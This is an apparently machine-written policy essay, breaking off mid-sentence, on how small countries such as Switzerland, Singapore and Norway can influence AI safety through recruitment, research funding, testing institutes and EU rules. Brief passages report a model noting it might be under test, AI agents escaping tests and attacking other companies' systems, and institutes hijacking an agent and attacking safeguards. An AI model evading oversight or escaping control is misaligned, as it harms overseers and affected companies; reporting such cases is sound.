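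Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. So far, these figures do not show small countries receiving the people who no longer go there. India's large outflow shrank at about the same time as America's inflow, which suggests that many people stayed at home. Some of the fall may also be temporary, or reflect moves that the data company has yet to record.

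LinkedIn's figures for 2025 are better for Singapore. They cover a much broader group, anyone on the site with AI skills, and show a net gain of 1.36 people per 10,000 members there, compared with 1.72 in Switzerland, 1.22 in the United States and 0.45 in Denmark. Luxembourg leads with 5.23, but another chart in the same Stanford HAI chapter gives it 7.76, so small differences mean little. Singapore may be losing some AI researchers while attracting people who use AI in banks and software firms. Those workers help the country adopt AI but have little effect on frontier models.

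The OECD.AI post's figure of 87 out of the 100 most-cited AI researchers counts anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States or China. The post gives no breakdown by origin and workplace, and the figure would still be correct if 60 of the 87 had emigrated to the United States and only 27 worked elsewhere.

Counts by workplace look very different. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a Japanese bank's newsletter, reproduces The Economist's counts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, by where the first author works. In 2025 China had 2,152 papers and the United States had 1,810. The next eight countries together had 1,299, about a quarter of the total for the top ten. First authors are often doctoral students, so these counts don't show where the 100 most-cited researchers work, but they are a better guide to where AI research happens.

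Singapore and Switzerland also do very well on this measure. Singapore came sixth with 157 first authors and Switzerland eighth with 129, both ahead of France. Singapore was not in the top ten in 2016, so a small country can clearly become a major place for AI research within a decade, whatever drew these people there.

Origin does matter if emigrants might come home. The Danish scheme was open to Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years, but they made up only a tenth of its users. A government that plans to staff a research centre mainly with its own emigrants will probably attract fewer of them than it hopes.

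### What ten recruits add

A recruitment programme can bring more researchers to the country, increase the amount of safety research done worldwide, or give the host government more influence over AI. Ministers like to announce arrivals, which are easy to count, but the number of arrivals is a poor measure of the other two outcomes.

Suppose a country recruits ten AI researchers, and five of them do safety research there. If the ten had not moved, three of them would have done safety research elsewhere. The country therefore gains five safety researchers, while the world gains two.

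The difference also raises the cost per researcher. At $500,000 each, the ten cost $5 million a year, which is $1 million for each safety researcher but $2.5 million for each one the world would otherwise have lacked. Hiring a well-known safety researcher from Berkeley gets more publicity but adds less to safety research than hiring someone new to the field. The government could do better by recruiting security specialists, mathematicians, or graduates who would otherwise have to leave research because they cannot get a visa.

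So far the example assumes that people work equally well everywhere. Let $p$ be the recruits' productivity in the new country compared with what they would have achieved elsewhere. The world's gain, in researchers' worth of safety work, is then

$$5p - 3$$

With better computing facilities and $p = 1.2$, the gain rises to 3. If the recruits are isolated and $p = 0.6$, it falls to zero, even though the ministry can still report five people doing safety research. Moretti's findings are a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

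If the groups that lost the three researchers replace them with people new to safety, the world gains five safety researchers rather than two. Hiring from one another would only move the vacancies between groups. Good safety researchers seem too scarce for employers to replace all three quickly, so the true gain is probably nearer two than five.

Counting the researchers a country recruits leaves out the effect of their leaving their previous jobs. A recruit might have tested models before release at a frontier developer, and their replacement there might be less experienced or less willing to object to a launch. The recruit's papers would then have to be very good to make up for the loss.

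None of these sums measures how much influence the host government gains. Ten researchers who publish good papers in Copenhagen can explain to Danish ministers what a developer's test results mean and whether a promised safeguard is likely to work, but they don't give ministers a say in what OpenAI releases. The host benefits from this advice even if the researchers would have done the same work in London, provided that officials ask for it and the researchers don't leave after two years.

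### Zurich

Zurich has attracted frontier developers more successfully than any other city in a small country. Google's largest development site outside the United States is there, with about 5,000 employees, according to Blick's *400 Jobs*. The article also reports that Nvidia has more than 300 employees in the city, which Nvidia has not confirmed. OpenAI and Anthropic both opened research offices there in 2024. Anthropic has only about 20 people in Zurich but has rented space for 150, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*. Swissinfo's *Bezos AI firm 'Project Prometheus' opening Zurich office* reports that a newer company, which Jeff Bezos founded with $6.2 billion, is also opening an office in the city.

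Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* says Switzerland has twice as many AI researchers per person as the United States. The ratio is 1.7 in Stanford's figures. AI companies come for graduates of ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, and for researchers already working there for other companies. Alexandre Meldem, whose foundation promotes Swiss AI, thinks neutrality also helps because it lets firms in Switzerland work across political divides. Neutrality has a drawback too, because Swiss limits on military exports could keep those firms out of foreign defence markets.

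Much of the growth has come from companies hiring each other's staff. OpenAI opened its office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who work on models that handle images as well as text (heise online, *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*). All three already worked in Zurich, so the move brought no new researchers to Switzerland. Meta hired all three in June 2025, about half a year later. Anthropic chose another former DeepMind researcher, Neil Houlsby, to run its site, according to *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* by Greater Zurich Area, the agency that promotes the region. Citing the Financial Times, the agency says Apple also recruited from Google for a laboratory in the city.

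These moves changed which company the researchers worked for, and may have spread some methods between companies. It is hard to see how they made any frontier model safer. They also show how little a host country can rely on a particular office, since OpenAI's founding team in Zurich left the company without having to relocate.

Universities struggle to compete. In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised research and engineering jobs in Zurich at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, while an AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 113,600 on average. Blick cites a count of former doctoral students at the ETH AI Center, the university's main AI institute, in which seven of the twelve whose careers are public went to American technology companies. The sample is small, and the other five may matter more for safety, but it suggests that Swiss taxpayers fund the training of many of the people the developers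 hire.

The centre has research partnerships with Meta, Google and IBM, according to Greater Zurich Area (2026), and Google also gave it half a million francs this year. That is less than one salary at the top of Anthropic's range. The gift would be a cheap way for Google to gain goodwill at a university whose researchers may one day have to criticise its models, though there is no evidence that it has influenced their work.

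Switzerland's ETH has researchers who work on the security of AI models, and at least once their work changed how frontier developers release them. In 2024 a team from ETH, Google DeepMind and several other institutions showed that an outsider could recover part of a commercial language model by sending it carefully chosen queries. OpenAI and Google altered their services to make the attack harder.

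The companies would probably have learned of the weakness at about the same time without the ETH researchers, because a group at the University of Southern California published a closely related finding within days. But the ETH researchers had co-authors inside the companies, which may have sped up the repair. Academics in a country with no developers nearby would find it harder to form such collaborations. The companies' offices may therefore help local academics reach the people who can fix a model, which is the best argument that hosting those offices has some value for safety.

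The Swiss government has gained much less. There is no public sign that it has obtained early access to a model, a role in testing or a promise about releases in return for hosting AI companies. Anthropic has an office in Switzerland, but Swiss customers still lost access to its newest models when the company had to withdraw them in June 2026.

Switzerland could try to bargain, for example by offering more work permits in exchange for safety tests, but its threat to withhold the permits would be weak. Anthropic's 20 people could work from London, and a quarrel with Google would put about 5,000 well-paid jobs at risk. Switzerland also attracts companies partly because it regulates lightly. Marc Pollefeys, a computer scientist at ETH, told Swissinfo that the country takes a "flexible and pragmatic" approach to new technology. It would be awkward for the government to add conditions after attracting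 offices this way.

Switzerland will host the 2027 world summit on AI, and its diplomats may achieve something there. That opportunity probably doesn't depend on the AI talent Switzerland has attracted, since India hosted the 2026 summit without a frontier developer of its own, and Switzerland was a popular place for negotiations long before Google arrived.

### Emigrants inside the developers

A country may affect AI more through the people who leave. Shane Legg grew up in New Zealand, earned his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in southern Switzerland, and co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, when few heads of government had considered the subject, he described AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. As a co-founder who held this view, he had more opportunity to affect DeepMind's safety work than any New Zealand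 minister has had since.

The Swiss institute IDSIA trained Legg and developed methods that DeepMind later used. Greater Zurich Area calls it "the birthplace of DeepMind", but the company began in Britain.

Of the people a country might attract, founders are the most likely to improve safety. They choose the first staff and set habits that later employees inherit, and without them the company might never have existed. An engineer who joins a company of several thousand people is easier to replace. She may persuade her team to delay a flawed model, but her presence makes a difference only if the company would otherwise have hired someone less careful.

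Even founders can lose disputes over how their company is run. DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years for more independence, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI, but the talks failed in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who spent much of his childhood in Israel, was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman, but within days he was calling for Altman's return. Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, has offices in Tel Aviv and California, so Israel gained some jobs from an emigrant's career.

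No government controlled either man's influence. A state can claim credit for educating such people, but that doesn't give it a say in what they do. New Zealand could not have told Legg what to do, and DeepMind would have had good reason to distrust him if he had taken instructions from its government. Emigrants may share the outlook of the country where they grew up, but they may just as easily have left because they disliked it.

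It can still make such careers more likely. Scholarships for study abroad, or paid placements with groups that test frontier models, would cost less than attracting a famous professor. If the aim is competitiveness, taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for people who then leave. But if the aim is safer AI, a New Zealander who improves a developer's tests in San Francisco is worth as much to the world as one who does so in Wellington, and possibly more, because the models are in San Francisco. This is also a reason not to recruit such people home too eagerly.

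### Whether general recruitment feeds capability research

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, so a programme open to all of them will mainly attract people who make AI more powerful or apply it to ordinary business. Critics conclude that a small country that recruits AI talent in general helps speed up the development of a technology it says it wants to control.

The jobs on offer in Zurich partly support them. HeadTopics' *Anthropic expandiert in der Schweiz* reports that Anthropic has advertised there for engineers in "post-training" and "cybersecurity RL". Post-training shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, and can make the model both more useful and less willing to help criminals. RL, or reinforcement learning, rewards a model for succeeding at a task. A model that gets better at finding weaknesses in software can help both defenders and attackers.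 Neither job is purely capability research, but a developer would want to fill both even if it cared nothing about safety.

Moving a capability researcher from California to Zurich does not by itself create more capability research, however. What matters is whether the move makes people more productive or draws in someone who would have done other work. Suppose a programme recruits 100 people. Forty do capability research at frontier developers and would have done so anywhere, five do safety research where four would have done so otherwise, and the rest work in banks and hospitals. If the new cluster makes everyone a tenth more productive, the world gains four researchers' worth of capability work and 1.5 of safety work:

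$$40 \times 1.1 - 40 = 4, \qquad 5 \times 1.1 - 4 = 1.5$$

People can accept these figures and still disagree about the programme. Those who want frontier AI to slow down will see it as a net harm, while those who think safety research must grow faster than capability research may approve, because the safety field is much smaller. If the world had 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capability researchers, the programme would enlarge the safety effort by 0.15 percent and the capability effort by 0.02 percent.

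Supporters of broad recruitment add that safety research and AI development need many of the same skills. A researcher who has trained large models knows how they fail, and a city with thousands of AI engineers gives a new safety group people to hire. But developers can also hire from the safety group, usually at higher pay, and Zurich's salaries suggest that this is the more common direction.

The policy a government uses to attract researchers affects the mix of capability and safety research. Tax relief favours capability research because it is worth most to people with the highest salaries. Cutting the rate from 55 to 30 percent saves 170,000 francs a year for someone earning 680,000, but only 37,500 for someone earning 150,000. A visa favours neither field at first, but its holder can usually change jobs later. Professorships and computing time are easier to reserve for a subject, so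 a government could offer them for safety research, along with grants to fund the work. This would attract fewer people and give the government less to announce.

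## Paying for safety research and testing

A government can fund safety research without bringing the researchers to its own country. A ministry in Oslo can pay for work in Berkeley or Bangalore, and once the researchers publish, developers everywhere can use the results. Many people who doubt that small countries can affect frontier AI in other ways think a small budget can achieve the most in safety research. They argue that the field is small and that companies underfund it because competitors can copy whatever they learn.

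Suppose a better way to detect deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of eight developers $4 million. They would save $32 million in total, but none would spend $10 million alone to save $4 million. A government could pay for the method and give it away.

### What $50 million a year would amount to

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion. As a share of those totals, a programme of $50 million a year would be

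$$\frac{50}{566} \approx 8.8\%, \qquad \frac{50}{1850} \approx 2.7\%$$

Nearly half of the growth comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, it committed seven times the hypothetical programme's yearly budget.

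These totals are rough. Manifund counts some money twice because funders pass it to each other, and a few entries include other causes, but the list leaves out governments and the developers' own safety teams. If those together spend as much as the foundations, the share for 2026 falls to about 1.4 percent. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety of AI agents. Nvidia values the gift at $250 million over five years, which equals the whole programme.

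AI safety research is less neglected than it was. If each doubling of its budget is worth about as much as the last, an extra dollar in 2026 buys less than a third of what it bought in 2025. Safety funding is still tiny compared with spending on AI development. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) implies that $50 million is at most 0.005 percent of the year's AI investment. As a share of safety funding, $50 million is more than 500 times larger.

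The money also comes from very few funders. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarks that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, whose models many grantees study. A government could pay for work that one foundation's staff dislike, or that researchers should not do with a developer's money. This may be a better reason for a small country to fund safety research than the amount it could contribute.

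A finance minister might still ask why the country should pay when foreigners would get nearly all the benefit. In the made-up country with a GDP of $500 billion, the $50 million programme would cost a ten-thousandth of a year's output. If an AI disaster would cost the country a full year's output, the programme would pay for itself at home by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000. If the rest of the field's money worked equally well, the whole field would lower the yearly chance by about 0.37 percentage points, so anyone who thinks the yearly risk is smaller than that cannot defend the programme on national interest alone. They would have to count the benefit to other countries, as governments do with foreign aid, on which Norway spends about a hundred times as much as this programme would cost.

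### Whether safety research also speeds up AI

The usual example of safety research that made AI more powerful is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down exactly. Five years later OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial AI race.

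Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that the method brought powerful AI forward only a little, because other people would soon have made language models useful by similar means, and that later safety research needed it. Nobody can check the first claim directly. But a government that had funded the backflip research in 2017 would not have known that it was helping to create a product with hundreds of millions of users.

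Less dramatic cases are common. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) consider only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They also expect better safety to increase the use of AI agents, since doubts about reliability and security are a main reason businesses hold back. More use brings developers more revenue, which they spend on the next model. Singapore's government regards this as a benefit, though people who want frontier development to slow down would not.

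Safety research can also help developers improve their models, but how much varies a lot by subject. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon but doesn't help developers build better models. Research on making agents more dependable helps both customers and developers. Tests fall in between, because a developer can train its models to do well on any test that researchers publish. A funder can reduce this problem by keeping some tests private, though other scientists then can't check them.

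### What researchers can do from outside

Much safety research needs no developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability in question. A university can download such a model, look inside it, retrain it and try to break its safeguards. The computing is affordable too. If a large open model needs 64 processors and each costs $3 an hour to rent, running it all year costs

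$$64 \times 3 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$1.7 \text{ million},$$

or about 3 percent of the $50 million programme. Training a frontier model to see how its behaviour develops would cost more than the entire programme.

Some questions also require access to closed models. Outsiders can't see how a developer uses an unreleased model inside the company, even though developers now rely on AI to supervise other AI there. Even ordinary tests are becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a British group, tested one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models for the company. According to Bengio and colleagues, the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's. A small country's grant cannot buy better access to a model's internal workings, which might help researchers judge whether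 the model behaves differently outside a test.

### Singapore's safety institute and its budget

Singapore probably has the most developed AI safety programme of any small country. In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre does the technical work, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, handles policy and relations with other countries.

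According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before the institute existed, funds the centre. The grant covers all of the centre's "trust technologies", including secure data sharing, and the training of 100 researchers in digital trust. Nanyang Technological University also lists digital identity checks among the centre's subjects. The grant is probably the same S$50 million that IMDA and the National Research Foundation promised to spend over five years, as The Edge Markets reported. If so, it comes to about US$8 million a year and runs out in autumn 2027. The institute doesn't give a separate figure for AI safety or say how many staff it has. By comparison, FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory in California, obtained commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

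More money is available for AI research in general. Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) describes a plan that runs to 2030 and includes responsible AI among its priorities. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) describes a separate grant scheme that offers joint projects up to S$1.2 million over three years, with up to S$900,000 for technical researchers and up to S$300,000 for scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

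The institute has chosen problems that richer testers tend to neglect. It worked with Japan's institute on translating safety tests, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. It also worked with Canada's institute to examine whether AI models grade other models' answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea's to study whether agents leak confidential data during routine tasks. A tester in San Francisco might never have noticed some of these failures, so the work could add a lot for its cost. It is less useful for the gravest risks, because a model that could escape human control would also be dangerous when used in English.

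IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes AI Verify as a testing framework and toolkit. Companies use it to check their own AI systems, through software tests and questions about how they manage those systems. The first version covered conventional prediction models, such as those that score loan applications, and Singapore later released Moonshot, a tool for language models. The government has since added the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes as a way to develop good practice in testing generative AI applications.

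In May 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, announced a scheme to accredit private testers. She explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that companies that want to test their systems ask whom they can trust to do it. Accreditation may well help a Singaporean bank or hospital choose a tester. It affects how people use AI in Singapore, but would influence frontier developers only if enough customers refused to buy models that failed.

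### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution is a list of research priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), developed around a one-day conference in April 2025. A committee of eight scientists from American, Chinese, Canadian and Singaporean institutions wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented, and the committee revised the text several times. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese research institutes took part, but only as individuals.

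The list has three areas:

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, more precise measurement, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- Control covers how to monitor a system after release and intervene when it misbehaves. It also includes tracking AI systems across society and preparing institutions for failures.

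Competitors could agree on this because safety information often gives little commercial advantage. Song and colleagues compare the situation to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about accidents. They also left out policy, which must have made agreement easier. The result covers most of the technical field, so it is more useful as an overview than for deciding which project a ministry should fund first.

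There is limited evidence that the Consensus has been used. Officials from IMDA wrote in *Strengthening global AI safety* that its purpose was a practical, shared research agenda. A year later Teo told the second conference that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects on the list, without naming a funder or an amount. The Consensus had a real effect if those offers led to research that nobody would otherwise have paid for, but very little if foundations merely cited it when making grants they had already planned.

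The second conference, the International Scientific Exchange of 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them. It also identifies urgent topics for each kind of risk, which makes it more useful to funders. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that agents should have only the permissions their task requires and that people should be able to interrupt them. Leading developers supplied information about their own practices for the report. Contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, a group that few governments could have brought together.

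Teo accepts that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest countries and that small states may not shape AI development on their own, but she thinks they can influence international norms together.

### What other small countries spend

Comparisons with other small countries are difficult because governments usually announce money for AI research as a whole. The yearly figures below are approximate. Each is the announced sum divided by the number of years it covers.

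| | Announced sum | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million, from 2022 | $8 million | Digital trust, including AI safety |
| Norway, AI research programme | 1 billion kroner over five years | $20 million | AI research, including its effects on society |
| Switzerland, Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million francs, 2025 to 2028 | $6 million, plus computing time | Open models such as Apertus, and their uses |
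| Israel, second phase of its national AI programme | 500 million shekels, to 2027 | $45 million | Research, computing, skills and government use |

None of these sums is specifically for safety. One of the research centres that Norway supports focuses on trustworthy AI, and the Swiss programme helps safety researchers by giving them a large model they can fully inspect. Israel's sum is the largest when converted to a common currency, but much of it pays for infrastructure and wider use of AI.

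Private donors from small countries appear to spend more on AI safety than their governments do. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give away up to $100 million in 2026, though its causes include animal welfare as well as AI. Estonia's leading funder is almost certainly Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Manifund reports that he is providing $34.1 million for grants in one 2026 round of his Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on extreme risks from AI. That is about $25 per resident of Estonia, and Norway would have to spend roughly $140 million to match it per person.

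Macroscopic has only 17 staff, so a small ministry could run a $50 million grant programme with perhaps a dozen people who know the field. A testing institute needs far more staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

### What a national testing institute does

A testing institute tries to find out, before a model's public release, what harm it could do if misused or acting on its own. The developer gives the institute access days or weeks before release, sometimes including a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Testers set the model tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network or planning a laboratory procedure, and compare its results with those of earlier models and human experts. They also try to get around the safeguards on the version that customers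 will get. The developer usually hears the findings first, and the institute may publish some of them later.

An unreleased model is private property stored on a company's computers, so a government institute can test it only if the developer agrees or a law requires the test. Developers often agree because they get free expert testing, and because a government may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no company does. A good result also reassures customers.

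These reasons favour large countries. Each additional tester takes up engineers' time and creates another chance of a leak. A developer that already works with the American and British institutes would gain little from admitting Norway's, unless the Norwegians could test something the others couldn't. A small institute can still buy access after release like any other customer, or study open-weight models, but it would then often find problems only after people had started using the model.

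Helping to test a model also does not guarantee that a government will keep access to it. Britain lost access to Fable 5 even though it had helped to test it.

### How small institutes share the work

Small institutes can avoid some duplication by dividing the tests between them. The main forum is a network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* listed ten countries and the European Union as members in 2024, and Singapore was the only small advanced economy among them. In the network's joint exercises, members run similar tests in different languages and compare results. Singapore supplied the software for an exercise on AI agents, so small members can contribute tools as well as receive them.

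Two governments can also make their own agreement, as Singapore and Britain did in 2024 on research, international standards and the exchange of knowledge. On 12 November 2026, Norway's digitalisation minister and Britain's AI minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI unit, are to share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, and to exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two countries' cyber security agencies will also take part.

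The ministers committed only to "explore" this cooperation, along with joint work on data centres and defence. Their statement creates no legal obligations, makes everything subject to available resources, and includes no budget or staff. It does not guarantee Norway access to any unreleased model, and Britain's institute may not be free to share what it has learned from developers in confidence. Norway could still save years by learning how an experienced institute designs its tests. It would then have people who can assess developers' safety claims critically, which is useful even if no developer ever changes a model as a result.

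### When developers act on outside findings

The argument for funding safety research depends on developers using the results. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. This is a serious problem for a small country, which can pay for a method but has little power to make developers in California use it. Funding a neglected method might therefore do less good than funding work that makes existing methods cheaper to use.

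Developers act when an outsider shows them a specific fault that is easy to fix. OpenAI and Google did so after the ETH Zurich team's 2024 attack on their models. This is good evidence that publicly funded scientists in a small country can affect a frontier developer, even if the companies would probably have fixed the fault without them.

The strongest case involves the American and British testing institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of manipulating the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. The British institute also spent months attacking OpenAI's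 safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased prototypes and to versions without some of the protections. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its systems and retrained some of its filters in response. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had an interest in appearing responsive. The account describes repairs, which were a small burden for OpenAI, and does not describe any release that the company delayed or cancelled.

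## Market rules and control of supplies

OpenAI voluntarily fixed the flaws that the American and British institutes found. A government can also try to compel a developer, either by setting conditions for selling AI in its market or by withholding something developers need. Both methods are difficult for a small country, which has few customers and seldom makes anything an AI company could not buy elsewhere.

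### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way multinational companies often follow European Union rules worldwide, even where no law requires it. They do so when selling one product everywhere costs less than making a separate one for Europe. Bradford thinks this happens only if the market is too valuable to leave, its officials can enforce strict rules, companies find it hard to treat the market separately, and the rules protect people who will not move away to avoid them. Consumers rarely emigrate over a product rule, but investors can easily move their money elsewhere.

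A made-up developer earns profits in proportion to GDP, which gives it $2.1 billion a year from the EU and $50 million from the made-up country with a GDP of $500 billion. Suppose one of them demands a new safeguard. Let $P$ be the developer's yearly profit in that market, $G$ the yearly cost of applying the safeguard worldwide, and $S$ the yearly cost of making a separate version for that market. The developer will apply the safeguard everywhere if

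$$G < P \quad \text{and} \quad G < S.$$

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $500 million to apply worldwide, and the developer would lose $50 million by leaving a small country's market. The small country cannot get the safeguard applied worldwide, because the developer would rather leave. The EU can if leaving its market would lose the developer more than $500 million, unless a separate European version would cost less than $500 million. If $10 million of extra paperwork would satisfy the small country's government, the developer will pay for it to keep the $50 million, but it will sell the same model as before.

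A small country can therefore have a Brussels effect only through the EU. Denmark, Finland and Ireland benefit from the size of the EU market, but they share control of its rules with the other member states. Most EU laws need the support of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, and Ireland has about 1 percent of that population. The European Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so Ireland could not fine a developer in Dublin for skipping a model test. Norway adopts most EU market rules through the European Economic Area but has no vote on them. Switzerland has no vote either, and an expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues thinks the country has made so few AI rules of its own because it relies on the reach of the EU's rules.

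### What the EU requires of developers

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the basic duties, which have applied since August 2025. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has heavier duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce the serious risks it finds, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". If a model exceeds the law's compute threshold for systemic risk, its developer can still argue that the model is an exception.

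A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and covers loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta refused in 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law, but the Commission may still find that they do not. Developers that have not signed have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

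### Whether developers can comply in Europe alone

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether these rules will spread. Christoph (2026) argues that AI developers can comply with one market's rules without applying them elsewhere. To comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, firms had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other customers. An AI developer, by contrast, can train one model, give European customers full risk assessments and give everyone else the legal minimum. This adds little cost because training the model is the expensive part. Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, since reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

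Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposing view that a developer that has signed the EU's code will probably follow it everywhere. The code's safety measures apply to the model as a whole, not to products built on it, so the developer would have to pay for a different model in each market to limit the code's effect to Europe.

Both are partly right, because the code requires several kinds of work. Reports are easy to confine to Europe. Filters are fairly easy too, since they are separate from the model and a developer can switch them on for only some customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable stronger safeguards than Mythos. Behaviour that a model learns in post-training is harder to confine, because the developer would have to train, test and run another model for Europe.

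The effects of testing are the hardest to confine to one market. If a European test shows a developer that its model can help someone make a weapon, the developer also knows this about the identical model it sells in Texas. It could still sell that model to Americans without safeguards, but it would have difficulty defending that choice in court after an accident.

A company can also avoid a rule by not releasing its product where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new image-processing models in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. European users then have to wait or use something else, while the rule does nothing to make people outside Europe safer.

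### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before that date, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, has more than 100 technical staff.

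The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, asking the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their official title suggests. After the companies replied, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems.

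Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the European Commission's new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents to reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission did not know how many had occurred or how many had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

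Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer, restricted a model or made a company change its model.

Two legal disputes could slow it down. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the tests in which the agents escaped. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. In the other dispute, Virkkunen said the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts, while Schwab and colleagues read it as allowing developers to do the tests themselves.

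The size of the fines may not matter much if developers don't expect to pay them. If the made-up developer has a turnover of $50 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Suppose that ignoring the rules saves it $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will obey only when it puts the chance of the full fine above

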